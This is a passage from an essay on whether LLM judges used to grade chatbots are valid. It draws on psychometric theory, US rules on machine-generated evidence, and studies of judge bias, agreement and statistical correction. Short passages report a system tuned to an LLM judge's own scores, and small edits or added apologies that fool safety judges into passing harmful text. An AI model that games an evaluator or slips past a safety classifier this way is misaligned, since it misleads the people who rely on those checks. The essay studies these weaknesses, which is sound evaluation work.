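Suppose a school sorts pupils into two maths classes with a test of 20 arithmetic problems written in English. Anyone who scores below 12 goes into the lower class. Ana, who has just arrived from Brazil, scores 9. When a teacher reads her a similar set of problems in Portuguese, she scores 17.

On the causal definition, the test is valid for measuring arithmetic among pupils who read English well, because differences in their arithmetic cause differences in their scores. Pupils who can't read English at all just guess, so the test isn't valid for them. Pupils like Ana are in between, because their scores depend on both their arithmetic and their English. Read literally, the definition makes the test valid for measuring *either* skill in this group, which seems too generous. A defender would have to add that a good test also keeps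 the influence of other causes small. Messick called this influence construct-irrelevant variance and counted it against validity.

Messick and Kane would ask what the school concludes from the scores and what it does with them. The school concludes that pupils who score below 12 haven't learned enough arithmetic. Ana's second score is strong evidence that this is wrong in her case, though it may be true of the native speakers. To place even native speakers in the lower class, the school also needs evidence that low scorers learn more there than they would in the other class.

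The definitions give different verdicts when the facts and the evidence come apart:

| Case | Borsboom and colleagues | Messick and Kane |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic causes the differences in scores, but nobody has studied the test | Valid | Not supported |
| Only English causes them, but a flawed study suggests that arithmetic does | Not valid for arithmetic | Supported until someone finds the flaw |
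| Arithmetic causes them, a good study shows this, and the school uses the scores to pick team captains | Valid for arithmetic | Not supported for this use |

The case in the top row is like that of the evaluator whose unchecked judge happens to be accurate. Borsboom's definition treats validity as externalists treat reliability, as a fact that users may not know. But it doesn't follow that people may use a test nobody has studied. In another paper, the same three researchers, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, separate what it means for a test to be valid from how we can know that it is and when we should use its scores. Someone can therefore accept the causal definition and still be a conservative about using tests. The dispute in psychometrics is narrower in this respect than the one in epistemology, because neither side defends relying on a test without evidence.

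The definitions affect what counts as a good check. Suppose an LLM judge responds only to length, and the acceptable answers in a sample happen to be the longer ones. The judge's verdicts will match human grades well. Someone who accepts the causal definition would add a serious error to some acceptable answers without changing their length, then see whether the scores fall. The scores wouldn't fall, which would expose a fault that the comparison with human grades had missed. The experiment can't replace the comparison, though, because a judge might detect planted errors and miss the ones chatbots usually make.

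McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, notes that in some areas it is unclear whether there is anything for a device to measure. If careful graders mean different things by "acceptable", there is no single attribute for a judge to respond to, so the evaluator needs to improve the rubric before looking for a better judge.

### From 600 acceptances to "the product is ready"

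The first step in Kane's procedure is to write out every inference between the observed performance and the final decision. Each inference rests on assumptions, and each assumption needs its own kind of support. If one inference fails, so does the conclusion, however good the evidence for the others.

Suppose the evaluator's company argues, "The judge marked 600 of the 1,000 answers acceptable, so the product is ready." Kane's usual chain has four inferences:

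| Inference | What it concludes | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | About 600 of these answers are acceptable | A comparison of the judge with reference labels |
| Generalisation | The chatbot gives acceptable answers to about 60% of prompts like these | A random sample of prompts, and enough of them |
| Extrapolation | Users will get acceptable answers about 60% of the time | A comparison of the test prompts with real use, and results from a trial release |
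| Decision | The company should release the product | The cost of bad answers, the benefit of good ones, and what people would use instead |

*Scoring.* The judge's count could fit 571 acceptable answers or 222, depending on the judge's error rates, so the company needs to know those rates. It also needs good reference labels. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, a paper about testing search engines and question-answering systems, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) call assessors "gold" if they know the subject and had the need behind the question themselves. They class LLM judges with crowd workers, as third parties who have to guess what the person asking wanted. Gold labels are expensive, so evaluators usually collect a small number and use them to measure how often the cheaper assessors are wrong.

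A past comparison may not support a new inference from a method's scores. Thomas and colleagues describe a system that Clarke and Dietz entered in a 2024 competition run by TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Clarke and Dietz knew that the organisers would use an LLM judge called UMBRELA, so they made their system re-rank its results according to UMBRELA's own output. The system rated well. UMBRELA had not changed, but a high score had become much weaker evidence of good search results. This supports Messick and Kane's view that validity belongs to a use of the scores rather than to the instrument.

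*Generalisation.* If the 1,000 prompts are a random sample, the standard error of a 60% rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 57% and 63%. Suppose the evaluator instead collected 20 answers to each of 50 prompts. If the chatbot nearly always does equally well on every attempt at the same prompt, the sample is effectively about 50 items, and the standard error is about 7 points even if humans grade all 1,000 answers.

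Extrapolating from a test to actual use can mislead because test prompts often differ from what people ask. Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 75% of easy prompts and 25% of hard ones. If 70% of the test prompts are easy, its acceptable-answer rate on the test is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%. If only 30% of users' prompts are easy, its rate in actual use is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%.

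Thomas and colleagues report that in the early years of TREC's web search competition, several teams found that using the links between pages didn't help their systems and probably made them worse. Links are extremely useful in web search, but the competition's tasks and relevance criteria didn't represent how people use the web.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) proposes a remedy that draws on both schools. Burden wants evaluators to measure capabilities, the hidden causes of differences in test performance, much as Borsboom's definition suggests. An evaluator who tests a system on mazes would report the largest maze it can reliably solve, because that figure doesn't change when someone adds easy mazes to the test. Burden also follows Messick in asking whether a test works for the subjects who take it. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, though dogs clearly have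 some intelligence. A test designed for people may be just as misleading about an AI system, either understating or overstating its capabilities.

Even a well-supported figure of 60% doesn't show that a product is ready. It might be good enough for a tool that suggests café names, but not for one that suggests doses of medicine. Evidence about the judge has no bearing on the inference from the figure to a decision about release. The company has to explain where its standard came from and what harm the unacceptable answers will do. Messick included such matters in the definition of validity because people use test scores to make decisions, but Borsboom would leave them out.

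Kane holds that more ambitious conclusions need more support, but he doesn't require a study for every assumption. People may accept an assumption that is plausible on its face unless someone has a reason to question it. This is close to Wright's distinction between conditions that need evidence and conditions that people may take for granted. The claim that the judge accepted 600 answers needs little support beyond a working spreadsheet. But the assumption that the judge can recognise an acceptable answer is not plausible enough on its face to accept without support, because judges differ and the whole argument depends on it.

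### What the testing Standards ask of a test user

Three American professional bodies, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition follows Messick and Kane in defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

The *Standards* divide responsibility between a test's developers and its users. Developers should supply evidence for the interpretations they intend. Before adopting a published test, users should study that evidence, including which population the test is for and which interpretations it supports, and should have a clear rationale for their own use of the test. If there is little or no evidence for that use, the user is responsible for explaining why they chose the test and for obtaining the evidence.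 The user is also ultimately responsible for deciding whether the developer's evidence fits the setting.

A user can therefore meet the *Standards* by reading a good study that someone else has done. The evaluator with the 1,000 answers has no such study of the judge and would have to do one.

The *Standards* recognise evidence from a test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how its parts relate to each other, how its scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using it. Some of this evidence comes from the test's own scores. If half the questions in an arithmetic test don't correlate with the other half, the test probably measures more than one thing. An evaluator can infer this without assuming that any of the scores are correct, and so without repeating Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge.

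### Rule 702: the judge decides before the jury hears

American federal courts make a similar demand of expert witnesses, and they can enforce it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in 2023, the proponent, meaning the party offering the expert's testimony, must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or whoever decides the facts;
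- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

"Reliable" here means roughly valid, not merely consistent.

The 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight. They let the jury decide how much to trust the testimony when the judge should first have decided whether to admit it.

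The standard applies to the judge's confidence in the method, which is different from the method's accuracy. A judge who thinks there is a 60% chance that a method is right 95% of the time can find that it is probably reliable, but one who is certain that it is right 55% of the time probably can't.

Under Rule 104(a), judges deciding whether evidence is admissible are not bound by the rules of evidence, except those on privilege. A judge can therefore consider a validation study offered to show that a method is reliable without first holding a hearing on whether the study is itself admissible. This prevents a regress in which the proponent must also show that the study's methods are reliable, and so on. The rule specifies where the formal checking ends, though it doesn't solve the sceptic's problem.

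### Rule 707 and evidence from machines

Rule 702 applies to an AI system's output when an expert relies on it, but doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert presents it. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In a lawsuit over the chatbot, an office assistant who ran the LLM judge could perhaps testify that it accepted 600 answers, but an expert relying on that figure would have to defend the method.

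The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft it published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have had to meet them. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, trial lawyers objected that the rule could still make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit.

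The committee revised the draft in May 2026 to refer to "artificial intelligence". The proponent would still bear the burden and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, though an expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and presenting good validation studies.

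The revised draft makes an exception that lets a judge take the reliability of an AI process as given if nobody could reasonably dispute it. This exception depends on knowledge that people already share, so it differs from the dogmatist's permission.

Proposed Rule 707 is not law and may never be. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. The experts who addressed the committee in Boston on 15 October had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching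 toward mothballing" the project.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another way to close the gap, using the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from telling a court what someone else told them. Solum (2026) reports in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* that Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems, so that a police officer couldn't simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Courts would then use the existing hearsay framework to decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule is probably the wrong tool, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The disagreement resembles the one over whether an LLM judge is more like an instrument or a witness. Here too, both sides would require some safeguard before a party could present the output.

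### A different default for deepfakes

The same committee takes nearly the opposite approach to deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Under its working draft, a party who claims a video is a deepfake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is. If the party does so, the other side must show that the video is more likely than not authentic.

This is much closer to the dogmatist's structure of default trust and defeaters. It isn't pure dogmatism, because a party offering a video must present some evidence that the video is what they say it is. But that standard is low, and the committee doesn't think a party should have to prove upfront that every recording it offers is genuine. Its reasons are mostly practical. Such proof would take time and money, and only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake claim.

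The committee can treat the two kinds of evidence differently without contradicting itself. Trusting evidence by default works tolerably well when problems are rare and the other side can notice them. A person who knows they never said the words in a recording has a reason to challenge it, but someone facing an AI system's conclusion may be unable to tell that it is wrong because, as Furman explains, the fault can be hidden in the program.

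### Do the court's reasons apply to a private inquirer?

Three features of trials make it sensible to demand proof of reliability, even if both the sceptic and the conservative are wrong about justification. First, jurors can watch a human expert answer hostile questions and decide how far to trust the answers, but they can't do this with a program. The draft note to Rule 707 therefore suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Second, each party chooses its evidence to win, so one that had tried five AI systems would want to present only the most helpful result. Third, the court has to reach a verdict, which is hard to undo if the method later turns out to be bad.

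An evaluator working alone, by contrast, can rerun the judge, read some of the answers and change their mind later. They have nobody to persuade and may have no stake in the result.

A court can also exclude evidence that someone may justifiably believe. Suppose a company's lawyers forget to present any proof that a program is accurate, and the judge excludes its output. An engineer who has tested the program for years can still justifiably believe that output. Rule 702 determines what a jury may hear and who has the burden of persuasion. An externalist could fully support it as a rule for trials while denying that a person needs prior justification to believe what a method indicates.

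The court's reasons become more relevant when an evaluator publishes results. Like jurors, readers can't question the LLM judge, and a company that evaluates its own chatbot has an interest in the result. It might try four LLM judges and report the one that accepted the most answers. A reader told only that the judge accepted 60% of the answers can't tell whether the company did this or used a single judge that it had tested first.

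## LLM judges used without a check: what goes wrong and what a check shows

Whether it is safe to trust LLM judges by default depends partly on how many are valid. If nearly all were, an evaluator who trusted an unchecked judge would rarely go wrong, whatever philosophers concluded about justification. Researchers ran several large tests of judges in 2025 and 2026, and the results vary widely by judge and task.

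### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually test a judge by reporting its raw agreement with human graders, which is the percentage of items on which their verdicts match. Raw agreement can be high by chance. Suppose a judge and a human grader each pass 80% of answers at random, without reading them. They would both pass about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both fail about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on about 68%.

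Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the grader agree on 85% of the answers and chance agreement is 68%, κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

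### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used three benchmarks (standard sets of test items with reference labels). For MT-Bench, experts compared pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one or declared a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness. RewardBench pairs a response that should win with one that should lose. The table gives results for five of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

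| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Position bias | Consistency when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.057 | 0.954 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18th) | 0.29 (19th) | 0.192 | 0.992 |

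On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the experts was between 79% and 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation for this gap, can't account for all of it. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figures leave out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them. The judges were probably good at picking the winner when the experts saw one, and much worse at recognising ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap between raw agreement and kappa averaged about 10 points.

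Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th as a judge on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. This is partly because all 21 judges did about equally well on MT-Bench, so a small difference could move a judge several places. But MT-Bench also measures agreement with experts' preferences, while JudgeBench measures how well a judge identifies correct answers. An evaluator who chose Llama 3.3 70B for its MT-Bench record would have had a poor judge of correctness.

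To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders. A judge without position bias should pick the first response 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points, yet it gave almost exactly the same verdicts when they reran it. Someone who tested only for consistency would have thought it the best judge in the table.

Stronger judges usually have less position bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Norman and colleagues compared eight judges and found that the weakest changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, while one of the strongest still changed 14.7%. They switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so some of these judges might do better in normal use.

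### Does the verdict change when the claim changes?

Someone who accepts the causal definition of validity will want an experiment as well as a comparison with human verdicts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on judges that assess whether a claim goes beyond its evidence.

The researchers edited claims in two ways. Harmless edits changed only the style, format or word order. Meaningful edits made a claim stronger, either by widening its scope (from "in this basin" to "in all basins") or by making it sound more certain (by deleting "may"). Three people who didn't know which version was the original decided whether each edit had changed the claim's strength. They then asked seven judges to score the claims, and set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

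On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout worst, at 9%. The judges changed their verdicts on 38% of the edits that widened a claim, but only 26% of those that made it sound more certain.

Most of these judges were small, cheap models. A judge might also detect a change but give the same verdict because its scale is coarse. The test covers only overclaiming, so it doesn't show that the judges would miss a plainly false answer. Still, it shows that a judge can be very stable and respond only weakly to what it is supposed to measure.

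Chen and colleagues also found that good results on popular benchmarks are weaker evidence than they look. A program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 67% of the human choices on MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. On RewardBench, always picking the shorter response gave the right answer about 60% of the time. A judge could therefore beat chance on these benchmarks without assessing quality.

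### Twelve judges mark the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to fit them to the results.

All 12 judges' marks for the Brazilian essays correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it. The correlations don't show this difference because taking 100 points off every essay would leave them unchanged. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

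Sunkavalli also compared five older models with newer ones from the same provider, and the average mark changed in every case. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, so a school that switched would have seen its pupils' marks fall sharply even though their writing was no worse. An evaluator who has checked one version of a judge therefore can't assume that the check covers the next version.

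Two of Sunkavalli's registered predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected new versions of a judge to differ in harshness but not in how well they agreed with people. In four of the five cases, agreement changed too. Correcting for harshness also made no detectable difference to which judges agreed best with the human marks.

Correcting the judges against a few human-marked essays reduced their error, but adding more essays helped only slightly. The typical error was 191 points without correction. Using human marks on ten essays to correct each judge's average reduced it to 167, 30 essays reduced it to 162, and 100 essays to 160. This correction removes a judge's general harshness but not its mistakes about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it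 still misjudged about a quarter of them. Running a judge several times made its marks more consistent but not more accurate.

The human marks for the Brazilian essays came from essay-correction websites and may contain errors. Any errors would affect how accurate each judge appears, but not the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient judges.

### Four doubtful assumptions

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted LLM judges based on four assumptions they hadn't examined properly.

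The usual evidence that LLM judges can stand in for people is that their scores correlate with human scores, but the human scores may be poor. Researchers often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, and don't always give judges the instructions that the human raters had. For SummEval, a popular set of news summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later papers asked judges to score one summary at a time or to choose between two. Some used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one didn't define fluency.

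Chehbouni and colleagues question the assumption that LLM judges are capable evaluators. They cite evidence that judges confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and that trivial changes to a text can fool them. In one study, small changes to harmful outputs made a safety judge classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology to unsafe text could be enough to fool a judge.

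Developers now use language models to write training data, to reward good answers during training and to grade the finished system. If the same family of models does all three, the judge may give higher scores to a system that has learned to write like the judge.

LLM judges usually cost less than human graders, but Chehbouni and colleagues want evaluators to also count the energy the models use and the income human annotators lose.

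The point about cost is relevant to whether to use a judge, but not to whether to believe its verdicts. The other three points do concern belief, but the paper's argument rests on other people's experiments, many of them with older models. The paper shows that these problems can occur but doesn't establish how often they do.

### Tasks that judges do well

The best results come from tasks with a definite right answer or very specific criteria. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct label on 95.6% of items. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers, each against a list of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which claims they contained. Across 180 answers, the judge was wrong about 4.7% of the checklist items. It missed only 0.1% of the claims that were present but accepted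 10.4% of those that weren't.

The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful edits in the test by Chen and colleagues. Asking whether it is a valid judge makes little sense without specifying what it is judging.

Zhu also shows why an evaluator needs reference labels to discover such an error rate. Test developers often calculate a statistic called KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, so it couldn't distinguish a judge that makes mistakes from one that makes none. In simulations of a judge with the same 4.7% error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

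*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots go along with breaches of research integrity, provides a good example of checking LLM judges against people. Three people each labelled 1,000 of the responses using the judges' own rubric. Their pairwise kappas were between 0.85 and 0.89, which makes their consensus a solid standard for comparison. Agreement, both among people and between people and judges, was lowest for prompts that disguised the request, a weakness that an overall figure would have hidden.

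*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Croxford and colleagues found in 2025 that a judge's ratings of clinical summaries matched human ratings as well as the human raters matched each other. Han and colleagues got weaker results when they used a judge to rate one-sentence interpretations of what teachers meant in interviews. Its scores broadly matched human ratings on which models did better, but not on how good the interpretations were. They recommend using such judges to weed out poor models, not to replace human raters.

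### Correcting the count of 600

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct its count, as in the examples that gave 571 and 222 acceptable answers. There is a general formula for this. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. If the true rate of acceptable answers is *θ*, the judge should accept a share

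*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests in medicine. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Suppose that the judge that accepted 600 of the 1,000 answers has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected rate is

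(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50,

so about 500 of the answers are acceptable, not 600. The correction doesn't always lower the figure. As Lee and colleagues point out, this judge would overrate a chatbot whose true rate was below 75% and underrate one whose true rate was above it.

The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both equally often. Dividing by a small J turns a slight mistake about the error rates into a large mistake in the result.

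### How many labels does the correction need?

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have graded, so the corrected rate is uncertain too. Suppose people grade 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers, and the judge gets 90 of the acceptable ones and 70 of the unacceptable ones right. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 60% with an interval of 57% to 63%, which looks much more precise but doesn't contain the true rate.

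With 200 human grades, the evaluator might get a more precise estimate without the judge. If people grade 200 answers chosen at random and accept half, the interval is 43% to 57%, narrower than the one from the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues compared human grades alone with corrected judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. They tested seven judges, and human grades alone gave the more precise estimate for all seven. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even a fairly small judge model was good enough to make the estimate more precise than human grades alone.

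An evaluator can also combine the human grades with the judge's verdicts. If people accept 100 of 200 randomly chosen answers and the judge accepts 120 of the same 200, the judge's rate is 10 points too high, and subtracting this from the judge's 60% gives 50%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts more weight the better they match the human ones. In this example it would narrow the interval to about 44% to 56%, as if people had graded some 290 answers instead of 200.

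*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it grades, correcting its bias can save at most half of the human labels. This limit affects anyone testing the most capable models, because no better model is available to judge them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition. The evaluator should choose the answers to label at random and shouldn't use the same ones to improve the judge's prompt.

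All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the graders make mistakes, the evaluator learns how often the judge agrees with the graders, not how often the judge is right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to account for these mistakes when the graders' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. The evaluator needs a further check to find those rates.

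### How a biased judge can reverse a ranking

Evaluators often want to know only which of two chatbots is better. If the judge has the same error rates for both, its errors cancel out to some extent. But those rates can differ. Suppose a second chatbot, B, gives acceptable answers only 40% of the time, but writes so fluently that the judge accepts 95% of its good answers and 60% of its bad ones.

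| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of acceptable answers | 50% | 40% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Rate at which the judge accepts answers | 60% | 74% |
| Rate corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 73% |
| Rate corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 50% | 40% |

The judge accepts 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 74% of B's answers, so B appears well ahead. Grading more answers wouldn't help, because the judge would favour B just as much on the new ones. Correcting both results with error rates measured on A wouldn't help either. The evaluator has to check the judge on each chatbot separately.

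*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two LLM judges ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' results with shared error rates widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 5. Both judges were very poor at grading Gemma's answers (J was 0.09 and 0.18), and Fiedler advises evaluators to treat every estimate with caution when J is that low.

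A judge may also favour related models. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a GPT-4 judge gave an advantage to other models from its provider. This bias doesn't explain Fiedler's case, since one of the judges that underrated Gemma 3 was Gemma 4.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* reports Brocai and Becker's finding that judges comparing texts disagree mostly about pairs of similar quality, which limits the effect on the overall order. An evaluator can therefore be more confident in a judge's ranking of two systems when the gap between them is large. But chatbot B was 14 points ahead in the example, so a large gap isn't enough unless the judge treats both systems alike.

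### When graders reasonably disagree

The correction formula also assumes that each answer has one right label. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, supposing that human graders agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. That isn't realistic for many criteria. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether "As I said before, the form is on the website" is rude.

Some items have more than one reasonable label, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The usual way of checking a judge hides this, because graders have to choose one label for each item and the evaluator then combines their choices into a single "correct" label. Guerdan and colleagues instead let graders mark every label they consider reasonable, and call the marked labels a response set.

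Making graders choose one label when two are reasonable can change which judge looks best. In an invented example, 60 of 100 replies are clearly polite or clearly rude, and either label is reasonable for the other 40. Graders who have to choose call all 40 polite. Judge X is right about 54 of the clear cases and calls the 40 borderline ones polite, so it agrees with the graders on 94 replies. Judge Y is right about all 60 clear cases but calls the borderline ones rude, so it agrees on only 60. The usual check of agreement with graders therefore favours X, although X gets six clear cases wrong and Y gets none wrong.

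Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual check sometimes selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one their method selected. Their performance measure allows an item to have several reasonable ratings, so someone who thinks each item has only one right label wouldn't accept the comparison.

An evaluator who has response sets still has to decide what to report. Suppose 450 of 1,000 answers are clearly acceptable, 400 are clearly not, and people could reasonably disagree about the remaining 150. Any count of acceptable answers from 450 to 600 is then defensible until someone makes the criterion stricter or more lenient. Collecting more grades under the same vague rubric would only show more precisely how often people choose each label. If the evaluator wants to know how many answers nobody could reasonably object to, the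 correct count is 450, but a judge could report 600 without making a single unreasonable decision.

### Are these findings a reason to doubt a particular judge?

An evaluator who has read this research has seen evidence against LLM judges, but it may not concern the judge they are using. They can therefore still believe that their own judge is valid.

Most clocks are about right, but the LLM judges people use vary widely, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench alone. An evaluator who knows only that they are using an LLM judge is like a volunteer in Wright's drug trial, who had no evidence that their own colour vision was faulty but knew that half the group had taken a drug that would make it so. Wright's case suggests that a well-founded suspicion can defeat the evaluator's justification for relying on the judge, even without proof that this judge is bad.

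The suspicion undermines only some of what the evaluator might want to believe. Suppose they think the judge could have any of the three pairs of error rates used so far for the count of 600. The true number of acceptable answers would then be about 571, 500 or 222, so they have lost their reason to believe that about 600 are acceptable, or even that most are. But in all three cases the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones, so they can still believe that an accepted answer is more likely to be acceptable than a rejected one.

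The evaluator's judge may be better than the studies suggest, because they tested models that have since been replaced, often on items chosen to be difficult, and researchers may be keener to publish failures than successes. But this doesn't show what the judge's error rates are, and new versions of a judge aren't always closer to human graders. In Sunkavalli's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was further from the human marks than Sonnet 4.5.

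General findings can also support trust. An evaluator who asks a strong model to check short answers against a specific list of facts knows that a similar judge made few mistakes on a similar task. This gives them some prior justification, though less than a direct check would, and how much depends on how closely the judge, prompt and answers match those in the earlier task.

For an evaluator who knows the research, it makes little difference whether dogmatism extends to LLM judges, because a dogmatist would agree that the evaluator has a reason for doubt and would want evidence that answers it. Under Goldman's condition on defeaters, the evaluator also needs that evidence, even if the judge is excellent.

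The positions still differ about someone who has never read this research. A dogmatist who extended the view to judges would have to say that this person is permitted to believe the figure of 600, while a better-informed colleague with the same judge is not, which seems to reward ignorance. The dogmatist could reply that people are also responsible for evidence they ought to have, and that anyone who evaluates AI systems for a living ought to know that judges vary. Only casual users, who can't be expected to follow the research, would then be permitted to believe the figure.

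A small check can remove some of the doubt. Suppose people grade a random 30 of the 1,000 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 27. The 95% interval for its rate of agreement runs from about 74% to 97%. If 15 of the 30 answers were unacceptable and the judge rejected 12 of them, the interval for its specificity is much wider, from about 55% to 93%. The evaluator now has good reason to think the judge is better than guessing on answers like these, but still can't tell whether the number of acceptable answers is closer to 600 or 400.

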